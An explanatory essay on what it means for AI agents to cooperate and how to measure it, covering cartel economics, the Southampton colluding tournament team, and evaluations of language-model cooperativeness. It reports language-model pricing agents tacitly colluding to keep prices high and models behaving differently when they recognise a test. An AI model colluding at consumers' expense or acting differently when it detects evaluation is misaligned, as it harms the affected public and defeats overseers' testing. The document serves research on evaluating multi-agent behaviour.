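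A total for a whole group is harder to justify, because adding one person's harm to another's requires a common unit. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) shows that even the obvious method, adding up each person's expected harm, can give inappropriate answers.

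## Whose welfare counts: cooperation and collusion

An observer must decide whose gains and losses count before calling an act harmful, a loss avoidable or an agent cooperative. The definitions above refer to "partners", "others" or "the group", which in most of the examples meant the players in the payoff table. When the players' choices also affect other people, counting those people can reverse the judgment.

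### Two firms and their customers

Suppose two firms sell the same product and production costs nothing. The price is P = 12 − Q, where Q is the total number of units they produce. If its rival produces q units, a firm earns the most by producing (12 − q)/2, and both firms do this when each produces 4. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16. Consumers gain the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay, which adds up to Q²/2, or 32.

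If the firms agree to maximise their combined profit instead, each produces 3. The price rises to 6, each firm earns 18, and the consumers' gain falls to 18.

| Output of each firm | Price | Profits | Consumers' gain | Firms' total | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 (competing) | 4 | 16, 16 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 3 and 4 (one firm breaks the agreement) | 5 | 15, 20 | 24.5 | 35 | 59.5 |
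| 3 and 3 (colluding) | 6 | 18, 18 | 18 | 36 | 54 |

If each firm can produce only 3 or 4 units, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 20, R = 18, P = 16 and S = 15, and producing 3 is the cooperative move. The thresholds for cooperating with a cooperator match those in the running example, at 2/3 for the altruism weight α and ½ for the chance of another round between two GRIM players. A cartel is therefore as good an example of cooperation as any in the earlier sections if only the firms' payoffs count.

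| Position | Counting only the firms | Counting consumers too |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to partners | a firm that plays Tit for Tat is nice, retaliatory and forgiving | it opens with the move that hurts consumers |
| Weight on others' payoffs | a firm with α of at least 2/3 keeps the agreement | a firm with any positive α produces 4 |
| Pareto improvements | the agreement is one | the agreement is not one |
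| Joint welfare | the agreement raises the total from 32 to 36 | it lowers the total from 64 to 54 |
| Capability | the firms can sustain an agreement | unchanged |
| Disposition | the firms are willing to cooperate | they are willing to gain at consumers' expense |

Only the verdict on capability stays the same, because keeping an agreement takes the same skill whoever pays for it.

Retaliation can also increase total welfare once consumers are counted. When a Tit for Tat firm punishes its rival by raising output, and the two end up producing 4 each, cooperation between the sellers has failed and they lose a total of 4, but consumers gain 14 from the price war.

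Even when consumers are included, the Pareto criterion doesn't clearly rule out the cartel. Forming it isn't a Pareto improvement because consumers lose, but neither is breaking it up, because the firms lose. Breaking it up can be a Pareto improvement if consumers compensate the firms. If consumers paid each firm 3 to return to competition, each firm would have 19 instead of 18, and consumers would have 26 instead of 18.

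Turner's definition of defection has a similar gap because its conditions don't cover joint moves. With equal weights for everyone, a firm that breaks the cartel agreement isn't defecting, because it raises total welfare from 54 to 59.5. But neither firm defects by joining the cartel, since a firm that cuts its output alone loses profit. The damage comes from both firms cutting output together.

### Pricing algorithms

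Human managers usually have to communicate to form a cartel. Economists have asked whether pricing software could keep prices high without anyone instructing it to. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that it can, using Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error how much each action is worth. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that these algorithms punished price cuts for several periods, gradually easing the punishment. They also needed long and costly training, which made it doubtful that firms would use them.

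Language models don't need such training. Fish and colleagues had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or saying that the rival was a computer. Each agent saw the prices, and its own sales and profits, for the last 100 periods, and could leave notes for itself. The agents could communicate with each other only through their prices. With a unit cost of 1, the formulas in the study imply a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92. At the monopoly price, the firms would sell about 73 units per period instead of 94.

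The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. One repeated that the agent should protect profitability, while the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. They were higher with the first, and total profits came close to those of a monopolist. Fish and colleagues report that these GPT-4 results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

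To find out why, the researchers reset the simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to follow a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods, much like the retaliation and forgiveness on Axelrod's list. However, the first prompt sometimes led to prices above the monopoly level, which hurt sellers as well as consumers, so skilful collusion doesn't explain everything the agents did.

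The effect also depends on which agents are competing. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and varied how far ahead they prompted each agent to look and how much information it had about its rival's past prices.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
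| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The 36% for three sellers doesn't necessarily mean prices were higher than with two, because the competitive price normally falls as sellers are added. Differences between the agents weakened collusion in most cases, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues also cite field evidence that algorithmic pricing raises margins only when all local competitors adopt it.

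How a firm sets up its agent also affects whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that saw the full price history and chose a price every period could keep prices high when they played one another. Agents that saw only summaries of the history, and set probabilities over a range of prices every 25 periods, moved towards the competitive price. When agents with different set-ups competed, one sometimes kept its price high while the other regularly undercut it, and both stayed above cost.

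Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal connotations. One of their results with older algorithms gives another reason to be careful with the word. Two copies of UCB, a simple learning rule that favours options it hasn't tried much, kept prices near the ceiling even though each copy learned only from its own profits. The pair harmed consumers as much as a cartel would, but it is hard to say that either copy was disposed to cooperate with the other. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers whatever process produces them. That is a good reason for a regulator to measure prices, but a high price alone doesn't show that the sellers are cooperating.

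All three studies model consumers as a demand formula. Consumers make no choices and do not appear in the payoff table, so a definition that counts only the players' welfare leaves them out.

### The Southampton team

Collusion can also sacrifice members of the colluding group. In 2004, researchers marked the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work with a new prisoner's dilemma tournament that used the same payoffs. Many of the 223 entries came from a University of Southampton team. Grossman (2004), in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, put the team's entries at 60, a figure that later papers repeat. The team's own account, *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007), lists four groups of 28, for a total of 112, just over half the field.

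The programs could communicate only through their moves, so each one opened with a fixed sequence of cooperation and defection that served as a password. What happened next depended on who was playing:

- An ordinary member that recognised its leader cooperated for the rest of the match, while the leader defected.
- An ordinary member that met an outsider defected for the rest of the match.
- A leader that met an outsider played a normal strategy, such as Tit for Tat.

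Leaving aside the password, a leader gets 1,000 points from a 200-round match with an ordinary member, while an outsider that plays Tit for Tat gets 199. Each ordinary member therefore puts the leader about 800 points further ahead of that outsider.

Southampton's team took the first three places. In the league without noise, the winner scored 117,057 and the best program from outside the team scored 100,611 (Slany and Kienreich, *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*). Many of the team's other programs finished at the bottom. In announcing the win, the University of Southampton (2004) described a solution that let agents "collude, rather than compete with each other".

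Critics said that the team had broken the spirit of the game, in which the two prisoners can't communicate. The organiser, Graham Kendall, replied that no rule forbade the strategy. The tournament had invited researchers to enter more than one player. Slany and Kienreich, who had also entered colluding programs, agreed that such signalling departed from the original idea but considered it a natural extension, since people also treat friends and strangers differently.

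A second objection was that the win depended on free entries and a prize for the top score. A post on a Princeton blog, *Tit for Tat*, argued that the average Southampton program had scored less than Tit for Tat, so the team would have earned more in total by entering only copies of Tit for Tat. This holds for matches within the team, where a leader and a member together earn 5 points per round instead of the 6 they would get from mutual cooperation. A reader of Bertram's *Iterated PD* (2004) answered that soldiers and martyrs also sacrifice themselves for a group's victory. Another reader objected that, unlike soldiers, the extra programs required no resources.

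The third dispute was over whether such a team could last. *Rumors of Tit-for-Tat's Death Greatly Exaggerated* (2004) predicted that natural selection would remove the losing programs and leave the winners without their helpers. Rogers and colleagues later found that this doesn't happen when moves often go wrong. With an error rate of one in ten, outsiders struggled to keep cooperating, while team members recognised one another and cooperated despite mistakes. In a simulated tournament with one leader and four ordinary members, the leader averaged 2.57 points per round and the members about 2.29, while the best of 18 outsiders averaged 2.22. The team also usually won when low scorers dropped out or high scorers multiplied between rounds.

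This version of the team fits the definition of collusion well. As the team grew from two to five members, the average score of an outside Tit for Tat player fell from 2.21 to 2.10, and that of an unconditional cooperator fell from 2.00 to 1.82.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the player was the individual program or the team. If each program was a player, the ordinary members in the noiseless league gave up their own scores for nothing. If the team was the player, they were tools for winning a prize, and no member of the team lost anything.

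Later rules limited the number of entries, but such limits are hard to enforce. Slany and Kienreich had submitted programs under an invented name, and the organisers apparently didn't notice. Slany and Kienreich also examined a later tournament and suspected two low-scoring programs of helping the winner, until they saw that the same two programs had helped their own entry without any arrangement.

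### Three rules of scope

In their 2020 Cooperative AI agenda, Dafoe and colleagues warn that cooperation can harm those it excludes and undermine useful competition. Hammond and colleagues list collusion as a type of failure alongside conflict and miscoordination. Adding a third firm to the duopoly illustrates the harm from exclusion. With three firms in the market, each would produce 3 and earn 9, and consumers would gain 40.5. If two firms keep the third out, they earn 16 each, but the third firm forgoes its 9 and consumers' gain falls by 8.5.

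To classify such cases, a definition needs a rule for whose welfare counts. The simplest rule is to count only the players' welfare. An observer can apply it without studying effects on anyone else, and it matches ordinary speech, since people say that thieves cooperate. Its defenders can call the two firms cooperative with each other and harmful to consumers, and treat these as separate facts. But whoever draws up the payoff table decides who the players are, so a developer could describe a price-fixing agent as cooperative simply by modelling its customers as a demand curve rather than as players.

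A second rule counts the welfare of the principals for whom the agents act. This makes sense for software, because a pricing agent has no use for the money it earns. The rule also avoids classing agents as cooperative when they work together against their own users, as can happen in the delegation games described earlier. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, though, each agent acts for a firm, so the rule gives the same result as counting only the players.

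That verdict can change with ownership alone. If the customers owned both firms in the duopoly, the principals would receive both the profits and the consumers' gain, which total 54 under collusion and 64 under competition. The agents would behave the same way and charge the same prices, but their agreement would now hurt their principals. The rule also favours people who have an agent, since it would count consumers who use buying software but not those who shop for themselves.

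The third rule counts everyone affected, so it is the only one of the three under which nobody can hide a victim by leaving them out of the model or not giving them an agent. The main objection is that nobody could compute the result. A change in price affects suppliers, workers and other markets, and no one can list all the effects or express them in a common unit. The rule also makes the Pareto criterion almost useless, because nearly every change in a large society leaves someone worse off.

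Counting more people's welfare does not always strengthen the case against a cartel. Suppose that each unit the firms produce causes pollution that costs the neighbours d. Total welfare is then 64 − 8d under competition and 54 − 6d under collusion. If d is greater than 5, the total is higher under the cartel, because the firms produce less. An observer who counted only the firms would approve of the agreement, one who also counted the consumers would condemn it, and one who counted the neighbours as well might approve of it.

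The same example suggests a partial answer to the objection about computation. An observer only needs to know whether the damage is above or below 5 per unit, and a rough estimate may be enough to tell. The observer can also ignore effects too small to change the verdict. If a rough estimate is impossible, the observer can still say whose welfare the verdict counts, for example by calling the firms cooperative towards each other and leaving open whether their agreement is good for everyone.

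## Which definitions can be turned into measurements?

Even when people agree on whose welfare counts, they still need a way to tell from an agent's behaviour how cooperative it is. A definition can be exact on paper and of no use to a tester, because it depends on payoffs that nobody knows or on a match that nobody played. A measurable definition should pass four tests:

- A tester can observe or find out everything that the definition requires.
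- The definition gives a number in situations more complicated than a two-by-two table.
- The number distinguishes an agent that is unwilling to cooperate from one that is unable to.
- The number stays the same when a tester changes something that shouldn't matter.

The definition partly determines which changes to a test should leave the result unchanged. Multiplying both players' payoffs by ten doesn't change any threshold in the running prisoner's dilemma. Multiplying only Column's payoffs by ten lowers the α at which Row cooperates with a cooperator from 2/3 to 1/15, but it doesn't affect which changes are Pareto improvements. The language of the instructions and the names of the actions shouldn't matter under any of the definitions, as long as the agent understands them.

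A constant score may come from an agent with firm values or from one that ignores the game. To tell them apart, a tester also needs to make changes that an agent with those values would respond to.

### What a tester needs to know

| Position | What a tester must know | What a tester can control | Does it give a number outside small games? | Does it separate unwilling from unable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
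| Responding to partners | which behaviour counts as defection | the partner's moves | yes, once someone has labelled the behaviour | no |
| Weight on others' payoffs | all payoffs in a common unit, and what the agent expects its partner to do | the payoffs, the partner, and whether the round is the last | only where the payoffs are known | only if the agent understands its options |
| Pareto improvements | how each party ranks the outcomes, and the starting point | the default outcome and the offers | yes, as the share of improvements the agent accepts or proposes | yes for explicit offers, no for improvements it never proposes |
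| Effect on joint welfare | everyone's payoffs in a common unit, and the total under different play | which agent takes part | yes, if a tester can rerun the situation | no |
| Capability | the best result the agent could have achieved | the agent's rewards and information | yes | only when the agent succeeds |
| Disposition | whether the agent could have acted otherwise, and at what cost | how clearly the tester presents the choice | yes, as a frequency | only after a test of capability |

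Researchers have already turned several of these definitions into measurements, such as rates of niceness and forgiveness, scores in the Concordia contest, and the self-interest level, which measures a property of games rather than agents.

Finding out what would have happened under different play is a practical problem, and it is easier to solve for software than for people. Nobody can repeat a wage negotiation with one negotiator replaced, but a tester can reset a simulation and run it again with a different agent. A common unit and a starting point are harder to supply because someone has to choose them, however much data is available.

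### Dilemmas in ordinary language

Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, made an early attempt that didn't depend on any one of these positions. They wanted a large collection of everyday scenarios, each with a known game behind it, so that a tester would know what each choice meant. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they used three other games:

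- a dictator game, in which one person decides how to split something;
- a version of the ultimatum game in which a rejection costs only the person who rejects;
- a game about punishing someone who has broken an agreement.

Prisoner's dilemmas were hard to write, and numerical payoffs made them harder. The researchers therefore asked paid writers to explain three things instead of assigning numbers: why both parties prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, why each gains by defecting whatever the other does, and why that gain comes at the other's expense. They still rejected 34 of the 80 dilemmas that people wrote, many of which were games of chicken or stag hunts. A version of GPT-3 wrote another 400, of which contractors accepted 34%.

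The researchers then checked the contractors' work on 20 prisoner's dilemmas. In 17 of them, they disagreed with the contractors' majority answer to at least one question. At that rate, only about 20 of the 136 machine-written dilemmas in the final collection of 786 scenarios are sound. For most of the others, a tester can't be sure that the choice labelled "defect" is a defection.

Chan and colleagues used the collection to test models from the GPT-3 family. Among those trained to follow instructions, larger models cooperated more and preferred more equal splits. Describing the scenario as a single meeting or an endless series of them made no significant difference, although a selfish player has a reason to cooperate only in the endless series. Telling the largest model to act as a game theorist significantly reduced its cooperation. Since the model could choose the selfish move when prompted,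 inability doesn't fully explain why it usually cooperated.

In 36 conversations, a model advised one of the parties. Its first advice was cooperative in 29 of them, and in 15 it suggested something that wasn't among the listed options, often that the parties should talk or negotiate. Multiple-choice tests miss such suggestions, even though finding an option nobody had considered can be an important part of cooperating.

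Later tests cover more games and newer models. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) matches AI risks, including coordination failures that earlier tests had neglected, to a small set of two-by-two games. *The multi agent minefield*, a forum post, reports that models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 62% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice, but only 44% of the time in prisoner's dilemmas. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, while people cooperate in about 37% of one-shot dilemmas. Differences between the companies that built the models explained more of the variation than differences in model size or reasoning ability.

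### A scale with failures at both ends

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides test materials for 28 propensities. One is cooperativeness, defined as a preference for teamwork, joint effort and sharing that can pull an agent away from what its task requires. The scale runs from −3 to +3, and the best level is 0.

| Level | Behaviour | Example of a wrong choice |
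|---|---|---|
| −3 | refuses to cooperate even when survival depends on it | a drone tries to lift a heavy beam alone instead of with five others |
| −2 | cooperates only when the stakes are extreme | none, if refusing would destroy its server |
| −1 | gives up some efficiency to work alone | builds a standard module from scratch instead of using the team's |
| 0 | cooperates when joint work raises expected value and declines when it doesn't | none |
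| +1 | accepts small losses to help a partner | swaps shifts, works 5% more slowly and misses a minor bonus |
| +2 | helps a partner at serious cost to its own task | co-signs a partner's failed audit and loses its department's budget |
| +3 | helps a partner whatever the cost | opens a secure laboratory for a compromised colleague |

Each question gives the agent a goal and three options. One option serves the goal, another shows the bias, and the last is wrong for an unrelated reason. An agent that often picks the last kind is probably confused, so these options provide a partial check on ability. Each question also has a range of levels at which an agent should answer correctly. If an agent passes the questions with a range of −2 to +3 and all the questions about over-cooperation, but fails those with ranges of −1 to +3 and 0 to +3, its level is about −2.

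The results depend heavily on the stated goal. In a single round of the running prisoner's dilemma example, cooperation would count as a bias in agents told to maximise their own points, so two agents at level 0 would both defect. The same agents would cooperate if told to maximise the total. The scale measures how faithfully an agent pursues its stated goal when other agents are involved, which is useful to someone whose agent works for a user. It is a much weaker measure of how much the agent cares about others, and the battery has a separate scale for altruism.

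Some of the wrong choices aren't cooperative by any definition considered so far. In one example, a salesperson splits a promising lead with a colleague, so both miss their quotas and lose their bonuses. An agent that chose to split the lead might be too accommodating, or it might be bad at predicting results.

Romero and colleagues had GPT-4o write the questions, then validated them by having GPT-5.1 judge the range for each one without seeing the intended range. For cooperativeness, the two ranges matched exactly in 261 of 420 questions (62.1%), and both ends were within one level in 97.1%. Across all 28 propensities, the figures were 30.5% and 83.2%. This shows that a second model mostly interpreted the questions as intended. The comparison didn't measure any AI system, and Romero and colleagues leave it to later experiments to test whether scores on their scales predict behaviour.

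### The case against more prisoner's dilemmas

Cecilia Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation argued in November 2025 that more experiments with the classic games would do little to show how advanced agents will behave. Besides the problems already mentioned with framing, familiar games and weak strategy, she points out that simple games are easy to score but have little in common with real situations, while in complicated games it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. She adds that cooperation resulting from weak strategy could falsely reassure people, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

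Experiments published since then show how large the effect of framing can be. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The payoffs were penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, and each model's instructions were to keep its total penalty low. The researchers then multiplied all four penalties by the same number, using ten values from 0.01 to 1,000, which changes only the unit. Over 10,000 games, the models' cooperation rates varied as follows:

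| Model | Lowest rate at any scale | Highest rate at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Changing the unit moved Grok across a range of 64 percentage points, almost as wide as the 70-point gap between GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6, the least and most cooperative models in another study. The average across models varied by only 15 points because the models often moved in opposite directions. The largest shifts came at the small scales, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models were responding to the size of the numbers or to how they were written.

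Han and colleagues also told each model either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. The game's story is a police interrogation, so "cooperative" might mean helping the police instead of the other prisoner. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't explain why Claude and Gemini followed the instruction at larger scales.

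The names of the actions can matter even more. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated at or near 100% of the time whenever the options were named "Cooperate" and "Defect", whatever the story or the payoffs. When the researchers renamed the options "Circle" and "Square", all four models switched to an irregular mixture of the two. The smallest model mostly defected in the famous games, as theory predicts. But when set to always give its most likely answer, it cooperated every time in two of six unfamiliar dilemmas. It seems to have recognised the famous games without working out the payoffs.

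### Contributions that help nobody

Tilli's worry about weak strategy is harder to test, because a generous agent and a confused one can make the same move. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found a situation that distinguishes the two. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. Nobody gets these contributions back. If the pool holds fewer than 120 units after the last round, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

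If the members split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only when p is above ½. When p is 0, a contribution costs the contributor and benefits nobody, so even the highest altruism weight can't explain it.

Four of the five models contributed anyway. The table shows how many of their 40 units players contributed on average at p = 0, when all six players were copies of the same model.

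| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, told that only its own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

In the original prompt, the pool was a "climate account" and the group "must" reach the target. Removing such language made little difference, but stating a goal nearly stopped Claude and Gemini from contributing, while Grok kept contributing. Claude and Gemini were evidently able to withhold contributions, and without a stated goal they seem to have contributed an equal share out of habit.

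Under the original prompt, all the models except Grok contributed about an equal share at every risk above zero, whether or not the target was worth reaching. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy had the higher payoff at each level of risk, but they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. A tester therefore can't assume that an agent will act on what it knows. Strong risk aversion could explain the contributions at low risk, but not those at zero risk.

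Both studies used models that companies might run in large numbers, not the strongest ones available. Huynh and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models trained to reason at length may contribute less to shared goods, so the behavior may not carry over to those models.

### Recognising a test

An agent may recognise that it is being tested even if it doesn't recognise the game. Tilli cites five studies on models that behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated, including Needham and colleagues' *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*.

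How much this distorts a score depends on how often the model notices it is being tested and how much its behaviour changes when it does. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test questions as tests and cooperates in 90% of those, but cooperates in only half of other cases. The measured cooperation rate would be 82%. In real use, if nothing looked like a test, the rate would be 50%.

A tester could ask the model after each question whether the question seemed like a test, then compare its answers to the questions that did with its other answers. But the model might be wrong or dishonest about which questions seemed like tests, and those questions may differ from the rest in other ways.

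### Measuring separate properties

Instead of scoring behaviour in whole games, Tilli proposes measuring the separate properties that make agents cooperate or fail to. Her list has five groups:

- motives, such as altruism, spite and how much the agent values future rewards;
- models of itself and others, including how well it judges whom to trust;
- communication and commitment, including keeping promises, persuasion, deception and threats;
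- norms, including whether the agent recognises them, follows them and punishes those who break them;
- strategy, including whether it looks for Pareto improvements and how easily others can exploit it.

Several positions in the table above reappear here as single items. Tilli doesn't claim that every property is desirable. Researchers would have to find out how strongly an agent has each property and how the property affects interactions between agents.

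The main advantage is that a tester can measure one property with many different tasks. A test of promise-keeping could involve a loan, a shared calendar and a software project, so the wording of one scenario would have less influence on the result. Tilli also expects that, at least in some cases, such tasks would be harder to recognise as tests. Measuring one property at a time doesn't guarantee this. The questions in Romero and colleagues' battery do that too, but each presents a role, a goal and three options, a format that a model could easily recognise as a test.

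The list also doesn't yet separate unwillingness from inability. In the forum version of Tilli's post, *Why another round of Prisoner's Dilemma is unlikely to be helpful*, several entries begin "Can and does the agent", including the one on threats. A "no" to that question could mean that the agent can't make effective threats or that it chooses not to. Tilli notes that many of the properties can be either capabilities or propensities, so a tester would have to split these questions.

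Her own main doubt is about the list of properties, which came out of a 2025 workshop. She says the properties overlap and there may be others, and she asks whether researchers' earlier results would become obsolete if they had missed or badly defined an important property. A later version, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds properties that appear only in relation to other agents. A tester has to choose partners to measure those, which brings back some of the difficulties of testing with whole games.

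### Do the properties predict what happens?

One reply to Tilli is that property scores are useful only if they predict how agents behave together, and only tests of whole scenarios can show whether the scores do so. She largely accepts this, and would use scenarios to check those predictions but not to grade agents.

Huynh and colleagues' mixed groups show that such predictions can work. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target of 120. When one Qwen player replaced a Gemini player, only 11 of 30 groups did, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. This result could be expected from what each model contributed on average when playing with copies of itself, since five Gemini players at 20.0 and one Qwen player at 18.4 make 118.4. With five Claude players at 20.9 instead, the sum is 122.9, and those groups did cope with a Qwen player.

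But the prediction required very precise scores. A rating of "contributes about an equal share" would have fitted all three models and missed the differences between them. The scores also depended on the other players. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about 20 units among copies of itself but only 10.5 beside five Grok players, who gave much more than their share. A tester who had measured Luna only among its copies would have expected almost twice as much.

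Tests of single agents also have a theoretical limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes pairs of agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe as a system. Testing agents one at a time can never rule out such pairs, though their existence doesn't show that they are common.

The two approaches work best in sequence. A tester can measure the properties, use them to write down a prediction for a particular mix of agents, and run the scenario several times with different wording and units. If the results vary with the wording, the scenario isn't yet a fair check on the prediction. If the results are stable but the prediction fails, the list is probably missing a property, or a property measured in one group doesn't carry over to another.
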